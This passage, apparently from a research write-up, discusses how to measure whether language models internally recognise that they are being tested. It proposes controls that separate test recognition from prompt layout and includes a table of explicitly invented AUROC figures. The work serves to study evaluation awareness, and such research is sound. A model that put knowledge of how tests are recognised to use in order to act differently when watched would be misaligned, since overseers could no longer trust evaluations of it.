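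A matched control needs prompts that differ in layout but not in whether they are tests. The experimenter could take ordinary user requests, rewrite half of them as multiple-choice questions, and score each model's direction on the two halves. A rising reading is evidence of growing evaluation awareness only if it rises faster than this control. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes for the same readings. The excess is the difference between the reading and the control on the normal scale.

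| Model size | Reading (AUROC) | Control, if reliance on layout is constant | Excess | Control, if reliance on layout grows | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

If reliance on layout is constant, the excess grows fivefold, but if reliance grows, the excess barely changes and nearly all of the apparent trend comes from layout. An experimenter who measured the control only on the smallest model would get a floor of 0.60 or 0.62 and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

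This comparison needs scores with a fixed sign. If the experimenter counts distance from 0.5 equally above or below, a direction that ranks tests below ordinary requests looks like a success. She should also choose the layer on separate prompts, because larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score. The prompt template also affects the scores, which differed substantially when Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on one 20-billion-parameter model. Several wordings are necessary too. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine, even on the generous assumption that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

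This control can set the floor too high, because a capable model might reasonably infer from a multiple-choice layout that it is facing a test. The rewritten requests would then elicit some of the test recognition that the probe is meant to measure, most of all in the largest models. Devbunova's design can avoid this problem because it varies context and layout separately. The experimenter can compare tests with ordinary requests in the same layout at every model size, without subtracting a floor. A score that rises with size would be evidence that larger models pick up something about testing beyond the layout, but a flat score would leave open whether they recognise tests by layout alone.
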